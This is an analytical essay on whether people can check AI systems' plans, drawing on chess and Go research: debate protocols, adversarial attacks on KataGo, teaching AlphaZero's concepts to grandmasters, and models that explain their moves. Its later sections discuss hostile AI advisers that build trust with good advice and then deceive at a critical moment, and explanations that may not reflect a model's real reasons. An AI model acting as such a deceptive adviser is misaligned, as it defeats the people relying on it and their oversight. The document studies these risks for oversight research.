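Chance causes another problem. In the simplest protocol for checking a simulation, the debaters repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of time until they disagree about a single step, as with the primes. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can choose the chance events so that every step looks plausible but the overall result is extremely improbable. For example, if each week has an independent one-in-ten chance of being unusually cold, one cold week is unremarkable, but the probability of 12 in a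 row is one in a trillion. Irving and colleagues left this problem open, and the 2023 protocols were designed to handle chance as well. The problem doesn't arise in chess because each move has exactly one result.

People may also be unable to judge a final step even when they can see all of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that ends at a single inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge might still be able to check the logic, just as someone who doesn't know what a zork is can see that if all zorks are blue and this is a zork, then it is blue. But they leave open whether people can do this reliably, or whether a debater could get away with a statement that only appears to follow. They also worry about questions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence at once, since a debate examines one line at a time. A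 reviewer's doubts about a plan often depend on evidence of this kind.

The evidence on human judges is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that debate made judges more accurate on questions about a short story in a 2023 experiment, in contrast to earlier work with the same set of questions. The 2023 researchers attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story at all, and the judges' freedom to ask questions.

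### When the AI knows more

Everything a chess engine has learned about chess follows from the rules, so its advantage over a person ultimately comes from computation. Debate theory makes a similar assumption about AI systems in general. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think an AI's advantage is more likely to come from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. They argue that no physical computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP-complete problems efficiently. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem of this kind, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

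Suppose the system predicts, based on a million maintenance records, that a certain type of transformer will fail more often below −15°C. Reasoning from agreed premises can't establish that. If the records are available, the debaters can use the prime-counting method again. They repeatedly halve the set of records in dispute until, after about 20 splits, they disagree about a single record, which the reviewer can look up. If the records are private, lost or unreliable, the reviewer has to trust the system's prediction.

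Lechner and colleagues also examine how debaters learn what the judge will accept, which earlier theory mostly ignored. They find that opposition is not always the best arrangement. In one case they constructed, debaters trained to oppose each other could be wrong on half of all questions no matter how long they trained, while cooperating debaters made at most one mistake.

Mistakes by the judge can do disproportionate damage in debate. In ordinary learning from feedback, k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows. In debate, on some problems, the learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge but a number proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times. These are worst cases and concern training rather than the review of a single plan, but they suggest that people shouldn't train a system on debates about winter gas supplies if the judges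 are only usually right about them.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Debate is one application of the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't evaluate alone, Leike says this principle holds across many domains. A bug in a large program is hard to find, but it is much easier to confirm once somebody points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail. Leike considers chess a particularly easy case because people can see who won without understanding the strategy.

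In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A task is easiest to check when people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Chess does well on all of these. Wei also gives examples of tasks that are hard to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

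The familiar arguments for the principle depend partly on which problems people choose. Problems in NP have solutions that are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Similarly, an AI system may be able to write a plan for the grid that no reviewer could check in a year.

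One answer is that reviewers don't have to judge every possible plan. They can reject anything they can't follow and ask for a clearer version, just as an editor can return an unreadable article without working out whether it is correct. Irving and colleagues make the related point that people may not want answers nobody can explain, even if those answers are better.

How much this helps depends on which plans the reviewer rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 plans have a serious flaw, and the reviewer rejects 15 of these, along with 40 of the 80 sound plans because they are hard to follow. Five of the 45 approved plans are then flawed, or about 11%, down from 20%. Requesting new plans until one passes doesn't lower that share further if they come from the same source. Now suppose the system has learned to make flawed plans especially clear, so that all 20 pass. A third of the approved plans are then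 flawed, compared with 20% if the reviewer had approved everything.

So rejecting unclear plans works if clear plans are more likely to be sound. A second system that searches for flaws can help to keep it that way, because a flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. This resembles the situation in chess, where one refutation is short but the claim that none exists covers 2.8 × 10^15 positions. A reviewer who fixes each flaw as it comes up will end up with a better plan, but can't infer that no flaws remain. (A computer-checked proof can rule out every counterexample to a precise statement, but few plans consist of precise statements.)

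It is also uncertain how often a flaw remains hard to confirm after someone points it out. People rarely come across such cases, but they might not recognise one if they did. Software offers a partial test, since someone who claims a program is insecure can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody understands the explanation.

Leike suggests testing reviewers by taking real answers from an AI system, secretly adding a flaw to some of them, and counting how often reviewers find it with and without help. In an experiment with text summaries, people found more flaws when they also had critiques written by a language model. The planted flaws may differ from the ones a system would produce by itself, so a good result wouldn't guarantee much about real plans. But nobody needs to know whether the original answer was right, so the method can be used well outside games. Leike is less confident about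 evaluating harder work, such as economic policy, and doubts that people have a good way to tell which policies are good.

### Perfect answers

Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, by working backwards from all possible checkmates. They have stored the results in databases called endgame tablebases. A player can look up whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss, and which moves preserve that result. The answer accounts for every possible reply, so a player can check a claim about the result without playing the position out.

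Some of the answers contradicted what experts believed. Endgame books generally treated two bishops against a knight as a draw until Ken Thompson's computer analysis in 1983 showed that the bishops usually win, although it can take 66 moves. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, which players considered routine, while a computer with a perfect database defended. He failed to win within the 50 moves allowed, and succeeded at a second attempt only after studying the ending.

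Tablebases also contain forced wins of more than 500 moves. Masters can replay them and confirm that White wins, but for long stretches they struggle to say what any particular move achieves. There may be no explanation shorter than the moves themselves. A reviewer who only had to approve White's next move could still do so safely, because the tablebase has already examined every alternative. Plans don't come with that guarantee, so a reviewer needs to understand at least some of the reasons behind them. As with these long wins, there may not always be reasons a person can follow.

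### What superhuman engines miss

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, and engines do make mistakes in them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces but can't break through, while Black can safely move the king back and forth forever (a fortress). People quickly see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White. Under the rules of chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If someone plays the position out, Stockfish's evaluation changes once that draw comes within range of its search.

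Here a person who would lose every game against the engine can correct it, and playing the position out shows who is right. Engines also correct themselves when given more time. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a database of openings on a small Go board, made by the leading open-source Go program. It reports that the great majority of lines counted as draws in 2024 still are, but that the evaluations of some other lines have changed a lot.

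KataGo has a more serious weakness on the full board. Go players take turns placing stones, and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the threat. The attack worked even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The attacking program is so weak that it loses to amateurs, and people have since learned to use the attack themselves.

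In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One, already in use by KataGo's developer, was to add positions with such rings to the training data. The resulting networks resisted the original attack well, but new attackers trained against them beat a December 2023 network in 65% of games and a May 2024 network in 56%, even though the May network searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched less but still played at a superhuman level.

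For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, then won 81% of games against that version at 512 positions per move. The third defence used a different type of neural network and also failed against rings. People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

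In a comment on *Beyond the board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer gives a plausible reason. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings are rare in those games, so it gets little practice with the huge variety of situations they can create. The two-stone mistake involves a rule against repeating an earlier position, which almost never matters. In these positions, the network's predictions don't change when the rule changes.

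This limits what a play-out can show. If two copies of KataGo play a position out, both may overlook the danger to a ring of stones, and the game may never reach the line that refutes their evaluation. Debate has the same weakness if both debaters are copies of one system, an arrangement Irving and colleagues recommend to make them equally strong. A reviewer would do better to include challengers with different training, even much weaker ones. Anyone who chose challengers by general skill would have passed over the program that first beat KataGo. However, that program had a great many practice games in which to find the weakness, and nobody can practise running a power grid through a winter that many times.

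It is unclear how well Go programs can resist these attacks in 2026. KataGo's list of updates, which runs to April 2026, includes stronger networks but no fix for the problem. A user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reports that Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing as if they had no idea what they were doing, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The post mentions no program except AlphaGo and includes no test games, so it is weak evidence about the latest networks.

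People can also beat KataGo without such tricks, with enough help. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*), Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game Shin simplified the position early to protect his lead.

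The newspaper adds that when an AI leaves an unsettled group of its stones alone, human opponents are almost certain it has an answer, and this affects how they play. They are usually right. But KataGo also leaves its stones alone when it has failed to detect that a ring is in danger, and an opponent can't tell whether it has an answer or has missed the danger without attacking the ring.

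## What the chess and Go explanation experiments relied on

A strong engine evaluates most chess positions better than any person, though it does make mistakes. Researchers who study explanations therefore use one as a reference engine and treat its evaluations as the right answers. They can use it to choose test questions, prepare lessons and mark results, often within seconds. Someone reviewing a plan for a power grid has nothing comparable, so what these experiments show about plans depends on how much of their success came from the engine.

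### Teaching grandmasters by example

AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines the most promising lines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside this network for ideas that people don't already have, and tried to teach them to four elite grandmasters.

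When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers used two layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights v, one for each activation, such that the weighted sum v·z of a position's activations z is higher when the concept is present in that position.

To find such weights without knowing the concept in advance, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t half-moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t half-moves of a rejected one. For each candidate concept, the researchers solved this problem:

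minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small leaves most weights at zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. T was 5 or 10. As written, the formula would also allow every weight to be zero, so the actual computation presumably required a minimum gap. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off later, and reversed the inequality for things that AlphaZero's line avoids, such as losing a piece.

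The comparison between chosen and rejected lines relied on the rules of the game, which determine exactly which position each rejected line reaches, and on AlphaZero's evaluation, which marked one line as better. A system that plans a power grid's operation over a winter might also keep its rejected plans, but it could compare only its forecasts of where they would lead.

Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected positions that fit it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

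The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games through the network, and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if patterns of activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

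"Novel" therefore means unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster might have had the same idea without playing it in the sampled games. The participants gave some independent evidence of novelty by describing some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

The lessons contained no verbal explanations, and nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, each grandmaster spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and two hours on new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

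In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreats to the natural square. The detour matters, though it looks like a waste of time, because in one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. If the pawn has advanced, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but otherwise White is lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first round and two of the four in the last.

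This contrastive explanation is very clean because the two positions differ by one pawn and anyone with an engine can check both. Nobody can check the effect of a second gas supplier this way, because the same winter can't be run both with and without one.

### What the grandmasters' scores mean

All four players solved more puzzles after the lessons.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
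| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which is 7 of 16. The players' combined score rose from 25% (13 of 52) to 47% (24 of 51).

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement if the puzzles in both rounds were equally hard. A cruder test that counts only gains and losses gives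 weaker evidence, since eight or more gains out of ten would happen by luck about 5.5% of the time.

The lack of a human control group is a bigger problem. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. No grandmaster studied random positions, so the players may have learned something general, such as to expect quiet, odd-looking moves, rather than the particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that it had only four participants.

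In this experiment, the researchers counted an answer as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move, unless the player gave the wrong reasons for it. They counted an answer as wrong if the player mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, which happened often in the last round.

Marking students on whether they agree with AlphaZero is reasonable in chess because its move is usually good. The researchers also had AlphaZero play the positions out against itself, and dropped any puzzle where the results didn't match its evaluation or where the predicted result changed along the lines they planned to show. But a student who learns an engine's weakness also gets full marks. A Go player taught this way by KataGo could earn a perfect score by ignoring the danger to a ring of stones.

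Applied to a plan, the same method would measure how well reviewers had learned to agree with the system. That could be useful if somebody had already established that the system was right. Otherwise, a reviewer might score highly while approving every mistake. The grandmasters never had to tell AlphaZero's bad suggestions from its good ones, so their scores don't show whether learning an engine's concepts helps people notice its errors.

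The lessons also failed for at least one concept, using extra space on the board to make up for missing material. In the first round, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on this concept, though not all the ideas behind it. In the last round, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero's line relies on the rook being badly placed there. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety, and that the concept might need more examples. The player had only four examples and an hour of study, shared with several other concepts.

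Some of the disagreements have little to do with knowledge. AlphaZero trained against itself, an opponent of equal strength, and got no reward for winning quickly, whereas people get tired and play opponents who make mistakes. In one queen ending, AlphaZero makes a pawn move that forces a dead draw. A grandmaster commented that many other moves also draw and that this was "the worst one" in practical terms. A player who sensibly kept the game going would have been marked wrong. In another drawn position, several moves were equally good but only one matched AlphaZero's, which the researchers describe as a shortcoming of their method for choosing puzzles.

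These differences in aims are small, but they affected which answers counted as correct. A planning system trained only to reduce costs might not choose a slightly more expensive plan that tired staff can carry out at night, and the reviewer would lose marks for preferring that plan on an exam based on the system's choices.

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine, and they don't say how to validate it in those fields. Their method for finding concepts might well work on a medical system, since it needs only activations and a record of better and worse options. It would be harder to establish that the concepts are true before teaching them to doctors.

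### Testing an explanation on new positions

Press and Golubev test explanations without teaching anybody. They reason that a good explanation of a move should identify a feature also present in other positions the move leads to. To make this testable, they have a language model write the explanation as a short program, called a motif, that returns true or false for any position. For example, a motif might check whether the player to move is ahead in material.

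The test uses 100 positions from master games. In each, exactly one move gives a clear but modest advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns by Stockfish's evaluation, and the alternative is at least 0.75 pawns worse. Stockfish plays both sides for at least six half-moves after each of the two moves, until no capture or check needs an immediate answer. It then branches into several plausible continuations. Positions that follow the good move and keep the advantage are the positives, and those that follow the weaker move are the negatives.

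A motif could separate these two groups by detecting an irrelevant effect of the first move, such as a pawn standing on a certain square. So Press and Golubev added nearby negatives. Each one matches a positive continuation until the last two half-moves, when the player with the advantage makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

The researchers show the language model four positives and four negatives, then run its motif on 24 new positions: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies, so a motif that is right about all the positives and negatives but only two of the nearby negatives scores 0.25, and one that always returns "true" scores 0.

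Language models did badly when asked directly. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.031. One of its motifs checked only that White's queen stood on one particular square and Black's on another. This motif fitted the examples the model had seen but was wrong about every nearby negative.

BinProp, the method Press and Golubev propose, first builds a stock of general motifs. A language model suggests one motif at a time, and a program tests it on 200,000 positions, half of which Stockfish rates as better for the player to move and half as worse. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it selects motifs from the stock that fit the example positions. With this method, Fable 5's score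 rose to 0.296, the highest of the eight models tested. All eight improved, although the uncertainty range for one of them includes zero improvement.

The score is more useful for comparing explanations than for measuring how good any one of them is. A score of 0.296 doesn't mean that the motifs explain 30% of a move. Random answers would average about 0.35, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies that would each be around one half. A relevant but incomplete motif, such as being ahead in material, can easily do worse than random guessing on the nearby negatives because they are so similar to the positives.

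Further tests suggest that much of the method's performance came from Stockfish's labels on the example positions. For four of the models, the researchers kept the stock of motifs fixed and changed how BinProp selected from it. Choosing at random among motifs that fitted the examples worked about as well as the full ranking. Ignoring the examples worked far worse, and Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%. Several other parts of the method had mixed effects. In short runs, three of four models did better when they suggested motifs without feedback.

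The preference was less clear among chess players. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but there were only 71 such choices and the interval still included 50%.

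The method also works in other games, with some exceptions. In Go, where KataGo replaced Stockfish as the reference engine, all eight models improved, and Fable 5 rose from 0.159 to 0.314. In draughts, seven improved, but Fable 5 fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

A useful explanation can also score low. When Press and Golubev adapted the written plans of Cui and colleagues to their test, the plans scored just 0.024, although such plans had helped both students and a language model play better. A plan sets out how to respond to different replies, while a motif describes what good positions have in common.

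A reviewer might want both. A property that holds while things are going well and stops holding after a bad decision is a warning sign that people could monitor after approving a plan. For the power grid, it might be gas in storage relative to the weeks of winter left. Nearby negatives would be good for testing such signs, if somebody could supply winters that matched successful ones until January and then went wrong because of one decision.

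None of these experiments measures faithfulness. BinProp uses Stockfish's evaluations but has no access to how Stockfish computes them, so it would produce the same explanations for any engine with the same evaluations. The AlphaZero study gets closer because its concepts come from inside the network. Schut and colleagues also showed that strengthening the activations for a known chess theme could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses such activations. But they did this for themes that people had already labelled. For the new concepts, the grandmasters saw only moves, and the researchers warn that their own verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

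### A model that explains its own moves

In most of this research, the engine and the explainer are separate programs. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, by Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, describes QUEEN, a system that chooses a move and gives its reasons in the same text. QUEEN connects the neural network of Leela, a strong chess engine, to a small general-purpose language model, which learns to read Leela's activations. The combined model writes an analysis of the position, a recommended move, a main line and an evaluation.

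Training began with questions about the board, such as which piece is on a given square, or which pieces attack a given piece after a sequence of five moves. A program wrote the questions and worked out the answers from the rules, so the supply was practically unlimited and the answers were always correct. By the end, QUEEN answered at least 96% of new questions of each type correctly. This stage was essential. At an early point in training, the model was rated 1782 with it and 514 without it, the same rating as a model that lost all its games.

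The researchers then gave the model several thousand analyses written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, as examples of the format. They had used Stockfish to remove any that recommended a mistake, defined as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points.

After that, the model learned mostly from its own analyses, over seven rounds. In each round it analysed many positions, named three promising moves for each, and then analysed the positions those moves led to. Another language model combined those three analyses into a new explanation of the original position. This works because the analysis of a position is usually better after one more move has been played, so each round teaches the model to anticipate what it would otherwise have discovered a move later.

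Stockfish checked nearly every step. If all three moves were poor, the program replaced the worst with Stockfish's choice. If the analysis of a resulting position recommended a mistake, the program started again from that position. It cut each line off before the first mistake and replaced the model's numerical evaluation with Stockfish's. It kept the new explanation only if its main line was better than the old explanation's at the first point where they differed. A round began with roughly 400,000 positions and usually produced about 250,000 training examples.

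QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters on the chess site Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. Each rating comes from 32 games against engines and has a standard error of very roughly 60 points. QUEEN's rating fell once along the way, from 2539 to 2434, which may well have been chance.

The researchers also trained a version that replaced the examples from GPT-5.6 Sol with sentence templates, filled in with features from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, such as pawn structure and king safety. This version did better in each of the first four rounds. So the training didn't need a leading language model to imitate, but the researchers didn't try it without a reference engine.

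On 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's recommended move was not a mistake 97.1% of the time, but its whole main line was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time. So in about 30% of positions, the recommended move was fine but the predicted continuation contained a mistake. This is less serious for a chess player, who can think again after the opponent replies, than for a reviewer who approves all the steps of a plan at once because of where they are supposed to lead.

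The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN received 4.45 for fluency and 3.51 for whether the moves and lines it discussed made sense, but only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly, such as calling something a fork only if it attacks two pieces. On that last measure, a 3 means the analysis is generally correct but contains serious conceptual errors, and a 2 means it consists mostly of such errors.

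This pattern fits the limits of Stockfish, which could reject a bad move but not a false statement about what the move does. The researchers suspect that such statements survive when the second language model combines the analyses. One example in the paper describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. A beginner or a simple program could have corrected this, but the training had no such check.

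The marks are also doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own analyses as well as its competitors', and it gave itself the highest mark for concepts, 3.61. The researchers gave the judge Stockfish's three best lines and a check of the main line for blunders, which should help with judging moves but much less with judging concepts. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that standard methods of using language models to judge chess commentary can't reliably detect factual errors. Its own method splits commentary into single claims and checks them with chess tools and expert notes. By this measure, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong when it had no tools. With tools, models made far fewer factual errors but still left out many of the ideas experts mentioned.

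Splitting an explanation into claims would be useful for plans too. Somebody can look up a claim like "The contract gives other customers priority," but a plan is also likely to contain many claims like "This makes the system more resilient," which are harder to check.

It is also unclear whether QUEEN chooses its moves for the reasons it gives. The researchers worried that it might simply copy Leela's preferred move and add a justification afterwards. They tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, and it differed from Leela in 53.8% of them, which makes plain copying unlikely. But a model can make its own choice and still write an explanation that had no influence on it. One could test for this by altering the reasons partway through the text and checking whether the recommended move changes.

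### From chess to robots and computers

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen suggest that their recipe could extend to other areas where an expert system acts well but can't explain itself, including robotics and computer use. They tested it only in chess. The idea is plausible for some tasks, and examining what the recipe requires helps identify which ones.

The method used in the chess and Go experiments needs a strong expert network. Some robots have one for tasks such as walking or gripping objects. The method also needs automatically generated questions and answers about the current situation and what follows from an action. In a simulated kitchen, a program can compute exactly where a cup is and where it will be after the robot's arm moves. In a real kitchen, the program has to rely on cameras, and a wet cup may slip.

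Training also requires trying three actions from the same starting point. This is possible in simulators and in many computer tasks, because researchers can save and restore a virtual machine's state. But restoring the machine does not undo an email the agent has already sent to someone outside.

Replacing Stockfish is harder. Suppose an agent is halfway through reorganising a company's files, and training requires knowing whether its next action lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. Without an evaluator, one could have the agent finish the task many times from the state before the action and from the state after it, then count the successes. Reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 290 runs from each state. Stockfish gives an estimate in a fraction of a second, and training QUEEN required such estimates for millions of positions. A learned evaluator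 would be much faster than repeated runs, but someone would have to check its estimates.

So the recipe seems most likely to work for short tasks that a computer can simulate accurately and score automatically. A robot that stacks boxes might qualify. The grid plan mostly doesn't, although parts of it might, such as predicting how electricity flows through the network when a line fails.

Even where the method works, the model learns the evaluator's mistakes. Stockfish rates some fortresses as clearly winning when they are draws. A model trained to agree with Stockfish would be rewarded for calling them winning too, and it could justify that mistake in fluent English.

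### What each step would need outside a game

All three studies also left out awkward cases. The AlphaZero study dropped positions with unstable evaluations, Press and Golubev kept only positions with a clear gap between the moves, and QUEEN's training discarded explanations that failed its checks. Leaving them out is sensible when positions are plentiful, but a reviewer can't set aside a plan because its merits are unclear, and an explanation would help most with such plans.

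The table below lists the main steps and what might replace them for a real plan. Several replacements involve a simulator, which restores fixed rules and repeatable trials, but only for what its builders thought to include.

| Step in the experiments | Condition it used | Possible replacement for a real plan |
|---|---|---|
| Find concepts by comparing chosen and rejected lines | The rules fix where each line leads, and the engine's evaluation ranks the lines | The system's rejected drafts, with forecasts of their results |
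| Check the puzzle answers before teaching | Play-outs by a strong engine | Simulations, or the results of similar past plans |
| Teach a concept through several puzzles | A large supply of comparable positions | Past cases and invented scenarios, if independent experts agree on the answers |
| Count AlphaZero's move as correct | An engine much stronger than people, and nearly the same aims | Plans with known flaws, some of them planted, so that agreement alone doesn't earn full marks |
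| Collect good and bad continuations of one position | The same starting point, as often as needed | Repeated simulations from the same starting conditions |
| Build nearby negatives | One late move can change while everything else stays the same | Simulations that differ in a single decision |
| Generate questions about the board | Complete information and exact rules | Questions that records can answer, such as the terms of a contract |
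| Remove explanations with bad moves | A cheap evaluation of every move | Automatic tests for some steps, and expert checks on a sample of the others |
| Measure strength in games against engines | Quick games with undisputed results | A track record of completed plans, which takes years to build |
| Have a language model judge the prose | Engine lines for checking moves, and very little for checking concepts | Separate checks of each factual claim, with people judging the rest |

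## Chess advice from advisers who may be lying

AlphaZero and Stockfish sometimes recommend bad moves, but nobody built them to make the player lose. A reviewer can't be so sure about the aims of an AI system that proposes a plan. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and Armstrong propose studying this problem with chess programs, some of them deliberately hostile. (An "oracle" here is an AI system that can only exchange messages with people.)

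Before each move, the player gets advice from a program that plays much better. A random draw determines whether the advice is meant to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result of the draw, and the odds are bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. The advice is therefore useful only to a player who can sometimes tell when it is good.

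At first, the player would also be a program, because the advisers would need millions of games to learn how to help or deceive. People could replace it later. To find out whether the player used the advice, researchers could make it choose a move first, then let it keep that move or switch to one an adviser suggested.

The researchers most wanted to know how probable it must be that the adviser is friendly before a well-trained player listens to it at all. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because people could then use a powerful AI adviser only if they already had fairly good reason to trust it. The researchers also wanted to vary the gap in skill, the length of the messages and the player's freedom to ask questions. If players did best by following only advice they understood, that would suggest that comprehensible advice is the key to using more powerful systems safely.

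A hostile adviser has a difficult job because it must suggest moves that look good to the particular player but turn out badly later, which takes knowledge of people as well as chess. If the opponent fails to punish a bad move, the player may notice how it could have been punished and stop listening to the adviser. If the adviser suggests strong moves to gain trust, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without help. A friendly adviser can also struggle to gain trust, because the best moves can look strange and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can.

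However, one lie at the right moment may be enough to change a game's result. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a strong engine secretly helps a weaker one. A single well-timed move raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.822. A bad move at a critical moment could presumably do similar damage.

Miller and his co-authors warn that AI developers who learn to outsmart a chess adviser might wrongly conclude that they could safely handle a far more powerful system. The researchers would trust a lesson more if it held across many games. Even then, practice with game advisers wouldn't help against a system that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests.

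### Ten doors and a trap

The paper uses a game to show when good advice proves that the adviser means well. One of ten doors hides a prize worth 10, another hides a prize worth 2, and the rest hide nothing. The adviser, who knows where the prizes are, suggests a door, and the player opens one. They do this twice, and the player keeps whatever was behind both doors.

A friendly adviser suggests the 10 first and the 2 second, for a total of 12. A hostile adviser could also suggest the 10 first to gain the player's trust and then suggest an empty door, but the player would still have 10. If it suggests an empty door first, the player realises that it is hostile and picks one of the other nine at random, which is worth 12/9, or about 1.33, on average. The hostile adviser therefore prefers to suggest an empty door first, and a player who finds the 10 can trust the second suggestion. Game theorists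 call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of adviser reveal themselves by behaving differently.

Even a suspicious player should follow the first suggestion in this game. Opening two doors at random is worth 2.4 on average, and following the adviser is worth more if it is more than about 10% likely to be friendly.

Now suppose one of the empty doors has a trap that takes 100 from the player, but only if the player opens that door second. If finding the 10 still made players trust the adviser, a hostile adviser would suggest the 10 first and the trap second, leaving the player with −90. Good advice in the first round therefore no longer proves that the adviser means well.

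If both kinds of adviser start by suggesting the door with the 10, the player can't use that suggestion to tell them apart. An adviser that was 50% likely to be friendly still is, and following its second suggestion is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 100 = −49 on average. If the player can stop after one door, opening the second is worthwhile only if the adviser is more than 100/102, or about 98%, likely to be friendly. A player who always stops there is safe and gives a hostile adviser no reason to hand over the 10, but misses the 2 that a friendly adviser would have added.

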